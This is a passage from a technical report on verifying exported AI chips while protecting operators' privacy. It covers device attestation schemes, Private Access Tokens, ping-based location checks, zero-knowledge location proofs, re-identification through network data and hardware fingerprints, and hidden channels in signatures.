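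Android phones can attest to their own state as well as to login keys. The phone's secure hardware signs a certificate that includes the operating system version and whether the owner has unlocked the phone to install a different operating system. Banks and streaming services use this to detect modified phones. Manufacturers originally installed the attestation keys at the factory, and Google's rules suggested that they share each key among at least 100,000 phones.

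Some of these keys leaked. Owners of modified phones shared them online and used software that intercepted attestation requests and signed false answers with a leaked key. Google publishes a list of revoked keys, but revoking a key shared by a batch of phones also makes the unmodified phones in that batch fail the strictest checks, and people using a leaked key can switch to another. This case is unusually relevant to AI chips because the person forging the attestation owns the device, has physical access to it and can take as long as necessary.

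In 2022 Google announced that it was replacing factory keys with remote provisioning, which it made optional in Android 12 and planned to require from Android 13. The new system works as follows:

1. Each phone's secure hardware has a unique secret key. The factory reads only the matching public key and sends it to Google.
2. The phone later generates fresh attestation keys and asks Google to certify them, using its unique key to show that it is genuine.
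3. Google returns certificates that expire after a short time, and the phone requests new ones before they run out.
4. Different apps receive attestations from different keys, so they can't use the keys to recognise the same phone.

The factory no longer handles any secret that could leak. If someone breaks into one phone, Google can stop renewing that phone's certificates without affecting other phones. Google also said that it had divided its servers so that the one checking a phone's identity does not see the new attestation keys, but outsiders cannot verify this.

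Remote provisioning uses the expiring credentials discussed earlier as an alternative to revocation lists. It shows that one company can renew certificates for a very large number of devices, although a phone that can't reach Google eventually runs out of valid certificates.

### Apple's anonymizing authority

In 2020 Apple introduced a service that issues a separate certificate for each website login. FIDO and W3C call such a service an anonymization CA, and FIDO's registry puts Android's attestation in the same category. The website can verify that Apple vouches for the device, but the certificate contains nothing that links it to the device's certificates for other sites.

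Janssen Project's *Platform Authenticator Support*, documentation for open-source login software, says that Apple's server receives only the new public key and a hash of the other registration data, and stores neither. The hashed data includes the website's random challenge, so Apple can't identify the site by hashing a list of likely names. But the cryptography doesn't prevent Apple from recording which device requested which certificate. Outsiders can't easily check the arrangement, because W3C uses the same data format for batch, attestation CA and anonymization CA certificates.

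Apple has since moved away from attestation for ordinary logins. Its passkeys, which replace passwords, normally come without attestation. Apple syncs them across all of a user's devices, so proof about one device would reveal little about the others.

### Private Access Tokens

In 2022 Apple announced Private Access Tokens, which let people skip CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to block automated visitors. The system divides knowledge among three parties. Apple, the attester, checks the device. The issuer, a company such as Cloudflare or Fastly, signs the token. The website accepts the token in place of a CAPTCHA.

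1. The website sends the phone a challenge that names an issuer it trusts. The challenge can include a fresh random number.
2. The phone hashes the challenge together with a random number of its own. It then blinds the hash, which means disguising it with another random number.
3. The phone sends the blinded hash to Apple and proves that it is a genuine device. Apple can also check the user's account and limit how many tokens each device gets.
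4. Apple forwards the blinded hash to the issuer without identifying the phone, and the issuer signs it.
5. The phone removes the disguise, which leaves a valid signature on the original hash. It sends this token to the website, which checks it with the issuer's public key.

The blinding can use RSA signatures, which work with remainders after division by the product of two primes. For a small example, let the product be 3 × 11 = 33. The issuer signs a number by raising it to the secret power 7, and anyone can check the signature by raising it to the power 3. Suppose the hash is 5 and the phone picks 2 as its random number. The phone multiplies 5 by 2^3 to get 40, which leaves a remainder of 7. The issuer signs 7 by computing 7^7, which leaves 28. The phone divides 28 by 2 to get 14. The website checks that 14^3 leaves 5, the hash.

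The issuer has seen 7 and 28, and the website has seen 5 and 14. Even if they compare records, they can't match the signing request to the token without the phone's random number, because some random number would also connect 7 and 28 to any other valid token.

| | Attester | Issuer | Website |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which device | Yes | No | No |
| Which website | No | Only if it has a separate key for that site | Yes |
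| Device's IP address | Yes | No | Yes |
| Finished token | No | No | Yes |

The attester and the website could still compare IP addresses and times. A dishonest issuer could also use a special signing key for one phone and recognise its tokens by that key. To prevent this, everyone needs a way to confirm that the issuer uses the same public key for all devices.

An overseer could adapt this system for a monthly census of chips. The manufacturer would act as the attester, a neutral body as the issuer, and the overseer in place of the website. Each chip would send the manufacturer its ordinary, identifying report, and the operator's server would do the blinding. Existing chips could therefore take part without hardware or firmware changes. If the manufacturer allowed one token per chip per month, the overseer could count chips by counting tokens.

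The fresh number in the challenge would also stop operators from stockpiling tokens, because nobody could prepare a valid request before the overseer published that month's number. The number would have to be the same for every chip, as with a census basename.

The manufacturer would still learn which chips answered each month. It could also inflate the count by requesting tokens for chips that don't exist. The issuer could inflate the count by signing extra tokens, but the overseer could catch this by checking whether it received more tokens than the number of requests the manufacturer forwarded.

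### Web Environment Integrity

In 2023, Google engineers proposed a broader system called Web Environment Integrity. A website would ask the browser to prove that it was running in a genuine environment. The browser would pass the request to an attester, such as Google Play on an Android phone, which would sign a verdict for the website. The engineers wanted to help websites detect bots and fake ad views without revealing enough information to track anyone.

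Most of the objections were about access to websites rather than tracking. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, opposed the proposal because it would let websites restrict which browsers and operating systems people could use. There might be no attester willing to vouch for a modified phone, a Linux computer or a new browser. Mozilla also worried about the effect on assistive software, search engines and web archives. Other critics expected websites to use the system against ad blockers, although Google said it did not intend to interfere with browser extensions.

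The engineers suggested randomly withholding the verdict from a small share of visits, to deter websites from turning away everyone without one. Critics doubted that this safeguard would last. Google abandoned the proposal in November 2023 and said it would work on a narrower version for video and audio embedded in Android apps.

Sadeghi and Stüble had raised much the same concern about Linux in 2004. Hiding a device's identity does not help its owner if the verifier refuses to accept that kind of device. Private Access Tokens provoked a smaller reaction, probably because a visitor without one could still solve a CAPTCHA. An AI chip treaty that recognised only attestations from American manufacturers could shut out chips made elsewhere. States would have to agree on how a new manufacturer could qualify and on an alternative, such as inspection, for chips that can't attest.

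### From phones to AI chips

Batch attestation would work badly for AI chips. FIDO's minimum batch is ten times the size of the entire group of 10,000 exported chips in the earlier example. If all 10,000 shared a key, an operator who extracted it could forge reports for any of them, and the overseer could not count the chips. The incentive to extract a key is also much greater. At $25,000 each, the 400 diverted chips would be worth $10 million, over 10,000 times the cost of the equipment that Chuang and colleagues used to extract keys from servers.

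A state might also leak a shared key on purpose, to end the inspections without openly breaking an agreement. It could extract the key from one chip and publish it anonymously. The overseer would then have to reject reports from all 10,000 chips, including those in compliance.

Using separate keys with an anonymizing service, as newer Android phones do, avoids both problems. NVIDIA might be able to offer a basic version for existing chips. It could check the identifying certificate for a chip's attestation key once, then issue a replacement that names only the chip model and the export licence. The overseer would see the replacement instead, so it would not learn the chip's permanent identity unless something else in the report revealed it. But the attestation key changes only when the firmware does, so the overseer could track each chip between updates. That would be enough to count chips,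 but it would be much less private than a pseudonym that changes every month.

Such a service would need more independent oversight than its consumer equivalents. People who buy an iPhone already trust Apple with their messages and photographs, so trusting its attestation server adds little risk. A host state has no comparable trust in NVIDIA, and dividing servers within one company, as Google does, would not reassure that state. The roles in Private Access Tokens are easier to divide between countries, and a host state could itself run the server that blinds the requests.

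Forged attestations also matter less on the web than in chip oversight. A website can also look for other signs of fraud, such as an unusual payment, and show a CAPTCHA if it is still unsure. It can tolerate some forgeries as long as most visitors are genuine. But an overseer looking for 400 missing chips among 10,000 would miss the whole diversion if only the 4% of reports covering those chips were false.

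## Ping-based location checks that hide the site

A chip moved abroad can still answer a census or prove that its firmware is approved, because its reply doesn't depend on its location. The main proposal for detecting such a move is to time the chip's replies to landmark servers, which are ordinary servers at known locations.

The check works because no signal travels faster than light. A landmark sends the chip a fresh random number, the chip signs it and sends it back, and the landmark times the round trip. Light covers 300 kilometres per millisecond, so in a 12-millisecond round trip the signal travels at most 3,600 km, and the chip is at most 1,800 km away. Signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of that speed, so if the whole route is fibre, the limit falls to 1,200 km.

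The chip is usually much closer than the limit, because cables don't run straight, routers add delay and the chip takes time to sign. Each extra millisecond adds 150 km to the limit at the speed of light in a vacuum, or 100 km at the speed of light in fibre. Landmarks therefore ping a chip several times and keep the fastest reply. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an implementation plan with no named author, suggests about 20 pings.

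A chip could also save time by signing after the timed exchange. It would first send the landmark a commitment to a secret random number. When the challenge arrived, it would immediately return a hash of the challenge and the secret number, then sign a record of the exchange. The landmark would time only the hash reply, and a hash takes far less computation than a signature. The secret number would have to stay inside the chip until it had replied, or a helper closer to the landmark could answer for it.

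### Combining several landmarks

Suppose landmark B is 800 km east of landmark A, and a chip answers A in 4 milliseconds and B in 6. At fibre speed, the chip is within 400 km of A and 600 km of B. Circles with those radii overlap in a lens 200 km wide and about 580 km from north to south, and the chip must be inside it. A landmark to the north or south could shorten the lens.

An operator can delay a reply but cannot make the signal travel faster, so cheating only makes the circles larger. A quick reply to a landmark is therefore good evidence that the chip is nearby. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* points out that a slow reply proves very little, because a chip in a forbidden country could be answering late on purpose. The overseer should therefore require proof that the chip is in a permitted area, not look for proof that it is in a forbidden one. AI Frontiers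 adds that an unusually large area of possible locations could itself prompt an investigation.

The speed-of-light limit is safe but gives large circles. To shrink them, the unsigned plan has landmarks ping each other and compare the delays with the known distances. For each delay, they use a maximum distance that covers about 95% of these observations. A smuggler could get around this maximum with a faster connection than the landmarks normally use. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), gives the example of dark fibre, which carries no other traffic and so avoids congestion and routing delays.

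The curve can also wrongly exclude a chip's true position. If ten landmarks each had an independent 5% chance of this error, at least one error would occur about 40% of the time. The plan therefore combines the measurements with a method that tolerates some faulty or compromised landmarks, and flags a chip only after suspicious results over hours or days.

### Sites near a border

A signal in fibre takes half a millisecond to travel 50 km and back. If a data centre is 50 km from a border, even a landmark in the same building would have to receive the chip's reply within half a millisecond to show that the chip is not across the border, or within a third of a millisecond if the check assumes signals could travel at the speed of light. The chip's own processing could use up that time. According to the unsigned plan, most GPUs also cannot run the protocol by themselves, so the server's main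 processor has to relay the messages, which adds delay.

Under the plan, the borders between Taiwan and China and between South and North Korea need many landmarks. Landmark density greatly affects how precisely a chip can be located. In the tests in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, the method located a B200 GPU to within 79 km where landmarks were dense, but a V100 only to within 298 km where landmarks were more distant.

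Satellite positioning is more precise, but IAPS notes that someone can fake GPS signals with about $200 of equipment, and that the real signals may not reach inside a data centre. The unsigned plan suggests using authenticated signals from Europe's Galileo satellites near difficult borders. The operator would have to install an antenna, and the overseer would learn the site's location almost exactly.

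Pings involve the same conflict between precision and privacy. If a landmark is close enough to establish which side of a border a chip is on, its pings also reveal the site's location to within a few dozen kilometres.

### Demonstrations, costs and accuracy

Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that developers have demonstrated delay-based checks on H100s using rented Google servers as landmarks. It also cites an IAPS estimate that a full system would need 100 to 500 landmarks, each costing about $25,000 a year, for an annual total of $2.5 million to $12.5 million. IAPS's own report gave a much lower figure of less than $1 million to set up and run a software-only system for several years. Even the highest estimate, spread over 100,000 GPUs, is $125 per GPU per year, which is small beside the price of the chips.

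Most evidence on accuracy comes from research on internet-connected machines other than AI chips. The unsigned plan cites a 2022 study by Kohls and colleagues that located machines in Europe to within about 100 km using 80 landmarks, and a 2024 study by Sheng and colleagues that got similar results in the United States using 450 landmarks. This accuracy is enough to tell that a chip is well inside a large country.

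The most thorough assessment of location checks for AI chips is *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen compared pings with physical, mail-in and video inspections, inventory software, satellite positioning and estimates based on nearby networks. They required a method to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, and found that only pings and physical inspections qualified.

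They also simulated more than 10 million scenarios with different assumptions. In an interview in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Feldgoise told Tavenner that inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings did. This result comes from a model, and nobody has compared the two methods on a large fleet. CSET describes the cost of a ping system as "feasible but non-trivial" and recommends inspections to follow up on leads.

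CSET also thinks the method's shortcomings have received too little attention. According to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), CSET puts the accuracy of pings at about 20 miles (32 km) at best, so they cannot reliably distinguish neighbouring data centres. Pings also cannot show who is using a chip remotely. The poor accuracy might help an operator hide its site, but it gives little protection to a rural data centre that is the only large one within 32 km.

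A bill in Congress would require location checks on exported AI chips, and manufacturers could add a secure, automated check with a firmware update, according to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026). NVIDIA announced on 30 November 2026 that it would require non-US "neoclouds", companies that rent out GPUs, to use its Fleet Intelligence software. Customers use the software, which already covers more than 100,000 GPUs, to verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that administers export controls.

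Fleet Intelligence was not designed to hide a site. It estimates a GPU's location from the delay between the GPU and NVIDIA's servers, about as accurately as looking up the network address, according to PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs*. NVIDIA says a program on each server also sends it data on power, temperature, utilisation and errors. The software's attestation feature supports the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations but not the H100's generation, so it may have no signed identity to attach to an H100's location.

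### A trusted operator that answers yes or no

An overseer may need to know only whether a chip is in a permitted country. It could let an independent company run the landmarks, combine the distance limits and report "yes" or "no" for each chip. CSET recommends that a BIS-certified third party run the system, although its reason is to avoid conflicts of interest rather than to hide sites.

The company would still learn the chip's identity, network address and timings. In the unsigned plan, the first landmark a chip contacts shares the chip's address with the other landmarks in range. The plan also suggests running landmarks in protected hardware to prevent tampering. The same hardware could delete the timings after each check, but whoever ran the surrounding network could still record the address.

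Even yes-or-no answers would reveal the site if the overseer could ask about any area. It could halve the search area with each question, so ten questions would narrow the location from a square country 1,000 km across to a square about 31 km across. The operator could prevent this by agreeing to answer questions about only one fixed area per licence.

### Hiding the distance by adding delay

Operators could also delay replies to hide a chip's exact location. If a landmark is 500 km from the nearest border, a reply within 3.3 milliseconds proves that the chip is inside the country, because even light could not make a longer round trip in that time. The operator's server could delay every reply to arrive just before the 3.3 milliseconds were up. The timing would then show that the chip was within 500 km, but not whether it was 20 km or 200 km away.

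This would not weaken the check, because the late reply still proves what the overseer needs to know. But it would require more landmarks, since a signal in fibre can travel only about 330 km each way in 3.3 milliseconds, and detours and processing reduce that further. A large country would need several, and a chip would reveal which landmark's circle it was in.

The host state could hide the network addresses by running a relay that forwards every ping to the right site, so that the landmarks see only the relay's address. The extra delay might cause some compliant chips to fail, but the relay could not make a distant chip pass because it doesn't have the chip's key. There is no known trial of this with AI chips. Its main attraction is that it needs no new cryptography, and the host state probably already knows where its large data centres are.

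### Proving the location in zero knowledge

With a zero-knowledge proof, the overseer would not have to trust the company's calculations. Each landmark would sign its measurement and give it to the chip's operator instead of the overseer. The operator would then prove that it held recent measurements of an exported chip, signed by approved landmarks, and that the area consistent with those measurements was entirely inside the permitted country. The proof would also have to hide which landmarks took part, since a list of the nearest ones would reveal the region.

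The overlap of several circles is always in one piece, so if it contains a point inside the country and does not touch the border, all of it is inside the country. The overseer could publish the border as a list of small squares, and the operator would prove that each square is outside at least one circle.

In the example with two landmarks, a border square 300 km east and 350 km north of A has a squared distance from A of 300² + 350² = 212,500. This is more than 400² = 160,000, so the square is outside A's circle. Comparing squared distances avoids calculating square roots inside the proof. A real proof would also allow for the width of the square.

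Checking the signatures would probably take more work than checking the geometry. Landmarks could use a signature method that suits the proof, but the operator would still have to prove that the chip's own certificates, which use ordinary signatures, are valid.

Published timings for whole location proofs come from devices other than AI chips. *Blockchain Based Zero-Knowledge Proof of Location in IoT* (2024) presents a system for services that depend on a user's location. Its repeated steps take about two minutes per proof, and a one-time step takes roughly nine times as long. At two minutes per proof, one machine would need about 14 days to check the 10,000 exported chips, which is fast enough for a monthly check but not for a daily one.

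Such a proof hides the site only from the overseer. The landmarks still see the network address and the timings, because they made the measurements. If the overseer runs the landmarks, it already has the information the proof is supposed to hide.

*Private Proofs of When and Where* (Girish, Gluch and colleagues, 2026) shows how to hide the timings from the landmarks too, and suggests using this to prove that a GPU is in a US data centre. The device encrypts its replies and times them so that it appears to be at every position on a list at once. Only the replies for its real position have to contain correct answers. The others are dummies, which the device can send before a challenge reaches it, because nobody can read them yet. The device commits to its encryption key at the start, and later proves in zero knowledge that the correct replies belong to a permitted position. It could also use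 the stored replies to prove where it was on an earlier date.

The scheme is still theoretical. It assumes that everyone has exact clocks and that signals travel at a fixed speed, which is not true of the internet. The work grows with the number of positions on the list. The privacy guarantee holds only against landmarks that follow the rules, even if they try to learn more from the replies. On the internet, the device would also have to hide its network address by some other means.

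### Anonymous signatures in the ping

Chips could instead sign the pings anonymously. A landmark would learn that some exported chip was within a certain distance, but not which one. To combine their measurements, the landmarks would have to use the same basename, so that each chip showed all of them the same pseudonym.

If the basename changed every month, the overseer could also use the pings as a census by counting the distinct pseudonyms that answered from inside the country. If an operator had moved 400 of its 10,000 chips abroad, those chips could no longer answer from inside the country, so the count would be 9,600.

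Anonymous signatures are slow compared with ping times. An EPID signature can take up to 20 milliseconds, which could add 2,000 km to the distance limit at fibre speed. The chip would therefore need to send the quick hash described earlier and sign afterwards, which would probably require new firmware at least.

The landmarks would have a network address and timings for each pseudonym, so they could group the pseudonyms by site. This would shrink each chip's anonymity set to the chips at its own site.

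| Method | Who learns the timings and network addresses | What the overseer learns |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ping | Whoever runs the landmarks, and the overseer if it receives their data | Each chip's identity and rough location |
| Trusted operator | The trusted operator | Yes or no for each chip |
| Added delay and a relay | The host state's relay; landmarks see the relay's address and a uniform delay | Each chip's identity and the circle it is in |
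| Zero-knowledge proof of signed distances | Whoever runs the landmarks | That an exported chip is in the permitted area |
| Anonymous signatures | Whoever runs the landmarks | The number of chips in the permitted area |

Some of these methods work better together. Combining anonymous signatures, added delay and a relay could let the landmarks count the chips in each circle without identifying the chips or their sites.

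### Registries of inspected data centres

A ping shows the distance to whatever holds the chip's key, which may no longer be the chip. If an operator extracted the keys of 400 chips, it could ship the chips abroad and keep the keys on an ordinary server in the permitted country, which would answer every ping on time.

Cheaters could also put a copy of a key near each landmark. Girish and colleagues cite proofs that colluding cheaters can defeat any timing scheme that uses only non-quantum messages, unless the scheme makes a further assumption, such as trusted hardware. For AI chips, that assumption is that nobody can copy the key. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel doubt that this holds against adversaries with physical access, and propose recognising each chip by its physical characteristics instead.

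Chuang and colleagues responded differently to the physical attacks on server processors, by accepting only machines known to be in secure buildings. *Proof of Cloud* calls its version "data center execution assurance" and has the cloud provider vouch for the building.

An inspector could visit each data centre and record the identifiers of its AI chips with the address. IAPS discusses a similar registry that would list each chip's identifier, its buyer and where it is in use. Mobile networks similarly check a phone's permanent number against a list of stolen phones. IAPS expects that combining a registry with pings would make large-scale deception impractical for most smugglers, though perhaps not for states.

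A registry links a named chip to a building, so it gives up the privacy that the other methods are meant to protect. It relies on guards and inspectors to keep attackers away from the hardware and doesn't make keys harder to extract. Since the operator under inspection controls the building, the overseer also needs safeguards such as tamper-evident seals and repeat visits.

The inspector could limit the loss of privacy by publishing only a hash of the registry, as with the export list, and letting operators prove in zero knowledge that their chips are in the registry. This proof would show only that a chip was in an approved building when the inspector last saw it, so someone would still have to check that it had not moved since.

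Neighbouring machines could do part of that work. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes systems that regularly confirm they are still next to each other, without revealing where they are. An operator could not remove a few chips from such a group unnoticed after an inspection. It could still move all 400 chips from the smallest site together, but a landmark could detect that by pinging one of them.

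## Re-identifying chips from small groups, network data and hardware fingerprints

An anonymous signature hides which chip made it, but the overseer can still see when it arrived, what network address it came from, and often other details attached to it. These can identify the chip even if nobody breaks the cryptography.

### The effective size of a group

An anonymity set includes every possible source of a message, however unlikely. Serjantov and Danezis proposed measuring anonymity by entropy instead in *Towards an Information Theoretic Metric for Anonymity*. If the possible sources have probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, the entropy *H*, in bits, is the sum of −*p* · log₂ *p* over all of them. They used *H* itself as the measure, but the effective anonymity set, 2^*H*, is easier to interpret because it is the number of equally likely sources that would leave an observer just as uncertain.

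If each of the 10,000 exported chips is equally likely to have sent a report, *H* is 13.3 bits and the effective set is 10,000 chips. But the four sites hold 80, 10, 6 and 4 percent of the chips, so they contribute 0.26, 0.33, 0.24 and 0.19 bits to the entropy across sites. These add up to 1.02 bits, which makes the effective number of sites 2^1.02, or about two.

Even this figure overstates the anonymity, because an observer who always guesses the largest site will be right 80% of the time. *Waterfiling* (2016) gives a more extreme example with 1,025 possible senders, where one has a probability of 1/2 and the others share the rest equally. The entropy is 6 bits, so the effective set is 64, but an observer who always guesses the most likely sender will be right half the time.

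An average can also understate the privacy loss for chips in small groups. If the overseer learns which site each report came from, the effective set of chips that a report could have come from falls from 10,000 to about 4,900 on average, but to 400 for chips at the smallest site. An agreement should therefore set a minimum size for the smallest group and a maximum probability for the most likely source. A minimum batch size like FIDO's 100,000 security keys would not be enough if an observer could rule out most of the batch.

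### Model, country, firmware and time

Large AI data centres are few enough that a public list would help an observer work out which one a report came from. Epoch AI, a research group, tracks 99 of them, which its *Methodology* estimates hold 46% of the world's AI computing capacity (90% confidence interval 30% to 79%). The five largest sites have the computing power of 1,475,000, 1,019,000, 818,000, 770,000 and 769,000 H100s. If each site held that many chips and all the chips were indistinguishable, a report from one of them would have an effective set of 4.8 sites. But a report from an Amazon Trainium chip would almost certainly come from New Carlisle, the only Amazon site among the five.

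Epoch AI often has to guess which chips a site contains from its owner and opening date. For example, it assumes that a Microsoft site running by the second quarter of 2025 uses NVIDIA B200s. An observer could do the reverse and guess the owner from the chip model. There are few likely owners, since five companies held 71% of AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI.

Knowing which country a chip is in helps identify it more when that country has fewer chips. In March 2025, the United States had about 75% of the computing performance in the dataset behind *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), and China had about 15%. Knowing that a chip is in the United States therefore rules out little. If a report came from Malaysia, an observer could start with the two sites there that Epoch AI names, both run by the company DayOne.

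Firmware versions are most useful for identifying a report's site just after an update. Suppose only the site with 600 chips installs the new version on release day. Any report with that version number must then come from that site. Once all four sites have updated, the version number no longer helps identify the site.

### Clues in the traffic

Network addresses and round-trip times can show which chips share a site, as they do in location checks. If a relay hides the addresses but forwards each site's signatures separately, a batch of exactly 600 signatures still identifies the site it came from.

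The report itself may also contain information that helps identify the chip. The IETF's attestation token standard has fields for location, the number of restarts, the time since the last restart, and a "boot seed", a value that stays the same until the device restarts. A verifier can subtract the time since the last restart from the time of the report to calculate when the chip started. This start time is the same in every report until the next restart, so it links reports even if their pseudonyms differ. If 10,000 chips had started at random moments over 30 days, almost every chip would have started in a different second from all the others. In practice, the chips in one server start together, so the start time would identify the server.

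Outsiders can also learn about restarts, because cloud companies announce them. Pingoru's *CoreWeave Outage History* reproduces a notice from CoreWeave, a company that rents out GPUs, about a power failure at its US-EAST-15A site in October 2026. CoreWeave said it would restart the air-cooled machines first and the liquid-cooled B200s afterwards. If those chips had been sending hourly reports under a monthly basename, the overseer would have seen a set of pseudonyms stop reporting and then resume in two waves. It could have labelled the pseudonyms in the second wave as B200s at US-EAST-15A for the rest of the month.

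Other notices are just as specific. IncidentHub lists CoreWeave's maintenance by zone and starting time, and outages.live's *CoreWeave* (2026) records a disruption on 26 November to liquid-cooled GPUs in a single data hall. Nobody is known to have matched such notices with attestation reports, but doing so would take little more than a spreadsheet. Unlinkable signatures would reveal less, since the overseer would see only that the total had dropped, though a drop of exactly 400 would still point to the smallest site.

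### Relays, batches and schedules

A mix is a relay that collects messages, shuffles them and forwards them together. For a monthly census, the mix could hold all 10,000 signatures until the deadline, then send them in one batch. That would hide their addresses, their order and the size of each site. But the overseer would not learn about missing chips until the deadline, and could not tell which site they were missing from. It would also need separate pings to check locations, because batching would hide how quickly each chip replied.

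Smaller batches give much weaker protection when a chip reports repeatedly under one pseudonym. *Quantifying Mix Network Privacy Erosion with Generative Models* (2025) points out that each message is mixed with a different set of messages, which lets an observer rule out some senders. Suppose the relay forwards random batches of 1,000, and an observer watching its incoming cables knows which chips contributed to each batch. The first batch containing a report under a given pseudonym leaves 1,000 candidates. The second leaves about 100, because only a tenth of those candidates would be in it by chance, and after four batches the observer has probably found the chip.

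For more frequent reports, the relay could hold some signatures back. Suppose 1,000 signatures arrive every hour, all from different chips, and the relay keeps a pool of 1,000 earlier ones. Each hour it forwards 1,000 chosen at random from the 2,000. A signature forwarded now has a 1/2 chance of having arrived this hour, a 1/4 chance of having arrived an hour earlier, and so on. This adds two bits of entropy, so the effective set is 4,000 chips instead of 1,000. About one signature in 1,000 would still be in the pool after ten rounds of forwarding, so Serjantov and Danezis suggest a maximum delay.

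They also describe an attack in which someone fills a batch with their own messages, so that the only unfamiliar message must be the target's. A relay for AI chips could stop outsiders from doing this by accepting only valid signatures, one per pseudonym, but an issuer could still do it by certifying chips that don't exist.

Having every chip report in the same hour on a fixed schedule would hide differences in when sites are busy. But a predictable hour would also make it easier to swap firmware before each check. The overseer could instead choose the hour at random and challenge every chip at once.

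A chip's failure to answer is harder to hide. Ordinary mixes can send dummy messages on behalf of quiet users, but a relay that could forge signatures for switched-off chips would make the census worthless. It is safer to give chips longer to answer. With a one-week deadline, a cooling fault like the 20-hour one that IncidentHub lists for US-EAST-15A in November 2026 would not show up, but the overseer would have to accept that a chip could leave the country up to a week before the count closed.

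Finally, chips could report less precisely. Rounding the starting time to the nearest day would put the 10,000 chips in the earlier example into about 30 groups of 333. Leaving the time out would be better still, unless the overseer needs it to investigate suspicious restarts. Operators should decide in advance which fields chips will report. *RATS Privacy Framework* (2026), a newer version of Ounsworth and Tschofenig's draft, considers the possibility that a malicious verifier uses attestation to extract sensitive data.

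### Fingerprints in the silicon

No two chips leave the factory exactly alike, and software can measure some of the differences. *DRAWNAPART* (Laor, Mehanna and colleagues, 2026) identifies people's devices using web browser scripts that measure the GPU. Websites can use browser fingerprints to track people or as an extra security check.

Tee and Happel developed a fingerprint for data-centre GPUs. Their program makes the GPU's processing units race to increase a shared counter, and each unit records the values it gets. The order in which the units reach the counter varies from chip to chip. The verifier supplies a random seed that determines which threads compete and how long each waits, so an operator cannot reuse an old answer.

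They rented 24 NVIDIA H200s and ran the program ten times on each chip with each of two seeds, for a total of 480 runs of about 2.9 seconds each. For every chip and seed, they registered eight runs and tried to identify the chip from the other two by finding the closest registered match. A single run identified the right chip 98.8% of the time. Using the better match from two runs raised this to 100%, with a 95% confidence interval of 98.5% to 100%. The error rate could be considerably higher among 10,000 chips, because many more of them would resemble one another.

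Tee and Happel wanted to use the chip's fingerprint to strengthen location checks, since a server with a stolen key could not reproduce it. However, an operator who made the program run 1% faster would gain 29 milliseconds, enough to hide a move of up to 2,900 km at fibre speed. They also say researchers still need to test whether the fingerprints survive transport, temperature changes and years of use, and whether someone could simulate a chip.

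The same fingerprint could defeat anonymous attestation. The proposal requires someone to record every chip's fingerprints before sale. Anyone who had those records and could run the program on a chip could identify it, even if its signatures hid its identity. An overseer could do this by renting the chip as an ordinary customer.

Customers can take this kind of measurement without special access. Alpay and Başaran (2026), in *Non-Uniform L2 Cache Latency Across the Streaming Multiprocessors of an NVIDIA L40*, timed how long each of an L40's 142 processing units took to read from a shared memory cache. The times ranged from 222 to 339 clock cycles, with a repeatable pattern. Two L40s had almost the same average, 277.5 and 277.8 cycles, but their patterns differed enough for a classifier to tell them apart every time. The patterns hardly changed after an hour at full load. Two chips are a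 very small sample. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* proposes a similar fingerprint as a hardware identity, but it also tested only two chips, and they were different models.

Some fingerprints identify only a chip's model. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) uses small numerical errors in a GPU's results, which differ between models but not between chips of the same model. An overseer could use these errors to check the type of hardware without identifying the individual chip. But an operator who concealed the model in its attestations might still reveal it in its results.

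An operator can refuse to run an overseer's fingerprinting program, but it would struggle to stop customers from running one, because the programs use ordinary operations such as reading memory and increasing a counter. An agreement that nobody records fingerprints before sale would be a better safeguard. A customer could still recognise a chip it had rented before, but could not use the fingerprint to look up the chip's serial number.

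### Identities hidden in signatures

The leaks described so far can occur even when a chip works as specified. A manufacturer could also deliberately build a chip to reveal its identity, and a host state that distrusts foreign hardware may want protection against this.

A tampered chip can hide a message in the random numbers that signatures contain. In 2017, Camenisch and colleagues objected to an earlier fix to TPM 2.0 because it let the TPM choose an extra number alone. A tampered chip could encrypt its serial number with a key it shared with the manufacturer and use the result as that number. Nobody without the key could tell the result from a real random number, and fourteen bits are enough to distinguish 10,000 chips.

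Removing the extra number does not close the channel. A chip could generate signatures until the last binary digit of one matched a digit of its encrypted serial number, which would take two attempts on average. It could also leak its whole secret key by choosing the *r* in its commitment predictably. In the earlier small example, the challenge *c* and the response *s* are both 5, and *s* = *r* + *c*·*tsk*, taking remainders after division by 11. Someone who knows *r* is 3 can subtract it from *s* to get 2, then find *tsk* must be 7, because 5·7 = 35, which leaves a remainder of 2. With the key, the manufacturer could recognise all the chip's pseudonyms.

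The 2017 repair guards against a tampered TPM by splitting the key between the TPM and its host. Faonio, Fiore and colleagues (2022), in *Subversion-Resilient Enhanced Privacy ID*, argue that this makes less sense for a processor feature like SGX, where the same company makes both halves. They instead place a "sanitizer" between the chip and the outside world:

1. When the chip joins the group, the sanitizer contributes randomness to the chip's secret key, so the manufacturer cannot choose the key in advance. The sanitizer receives a token for checking later signatures.
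2. The chip attaches an extra proof to each signature. The sanitizer uses its token to check that the chip signed with the key from step 1 and not with another key that the manufacturer knows.
3. The sanitizer removes the extra proof and changes all the random parts of the signature, which destroys any hidden message but leaves the signature valid.

The sanitizer holds no secrets for an attacker to steal. It also doesn't need to reply to the chip, so it could run on a gateway at the edge of a data centre, on hardware from a different manufacturer. The signatures contain 28 + 2*n* group elements, compared with 8 + 5*n* for ordinary EPID, where *n* is the number of signatures on the revocation list. With 500 revoked signatures, that is 1,028 elements instead of 2,508.

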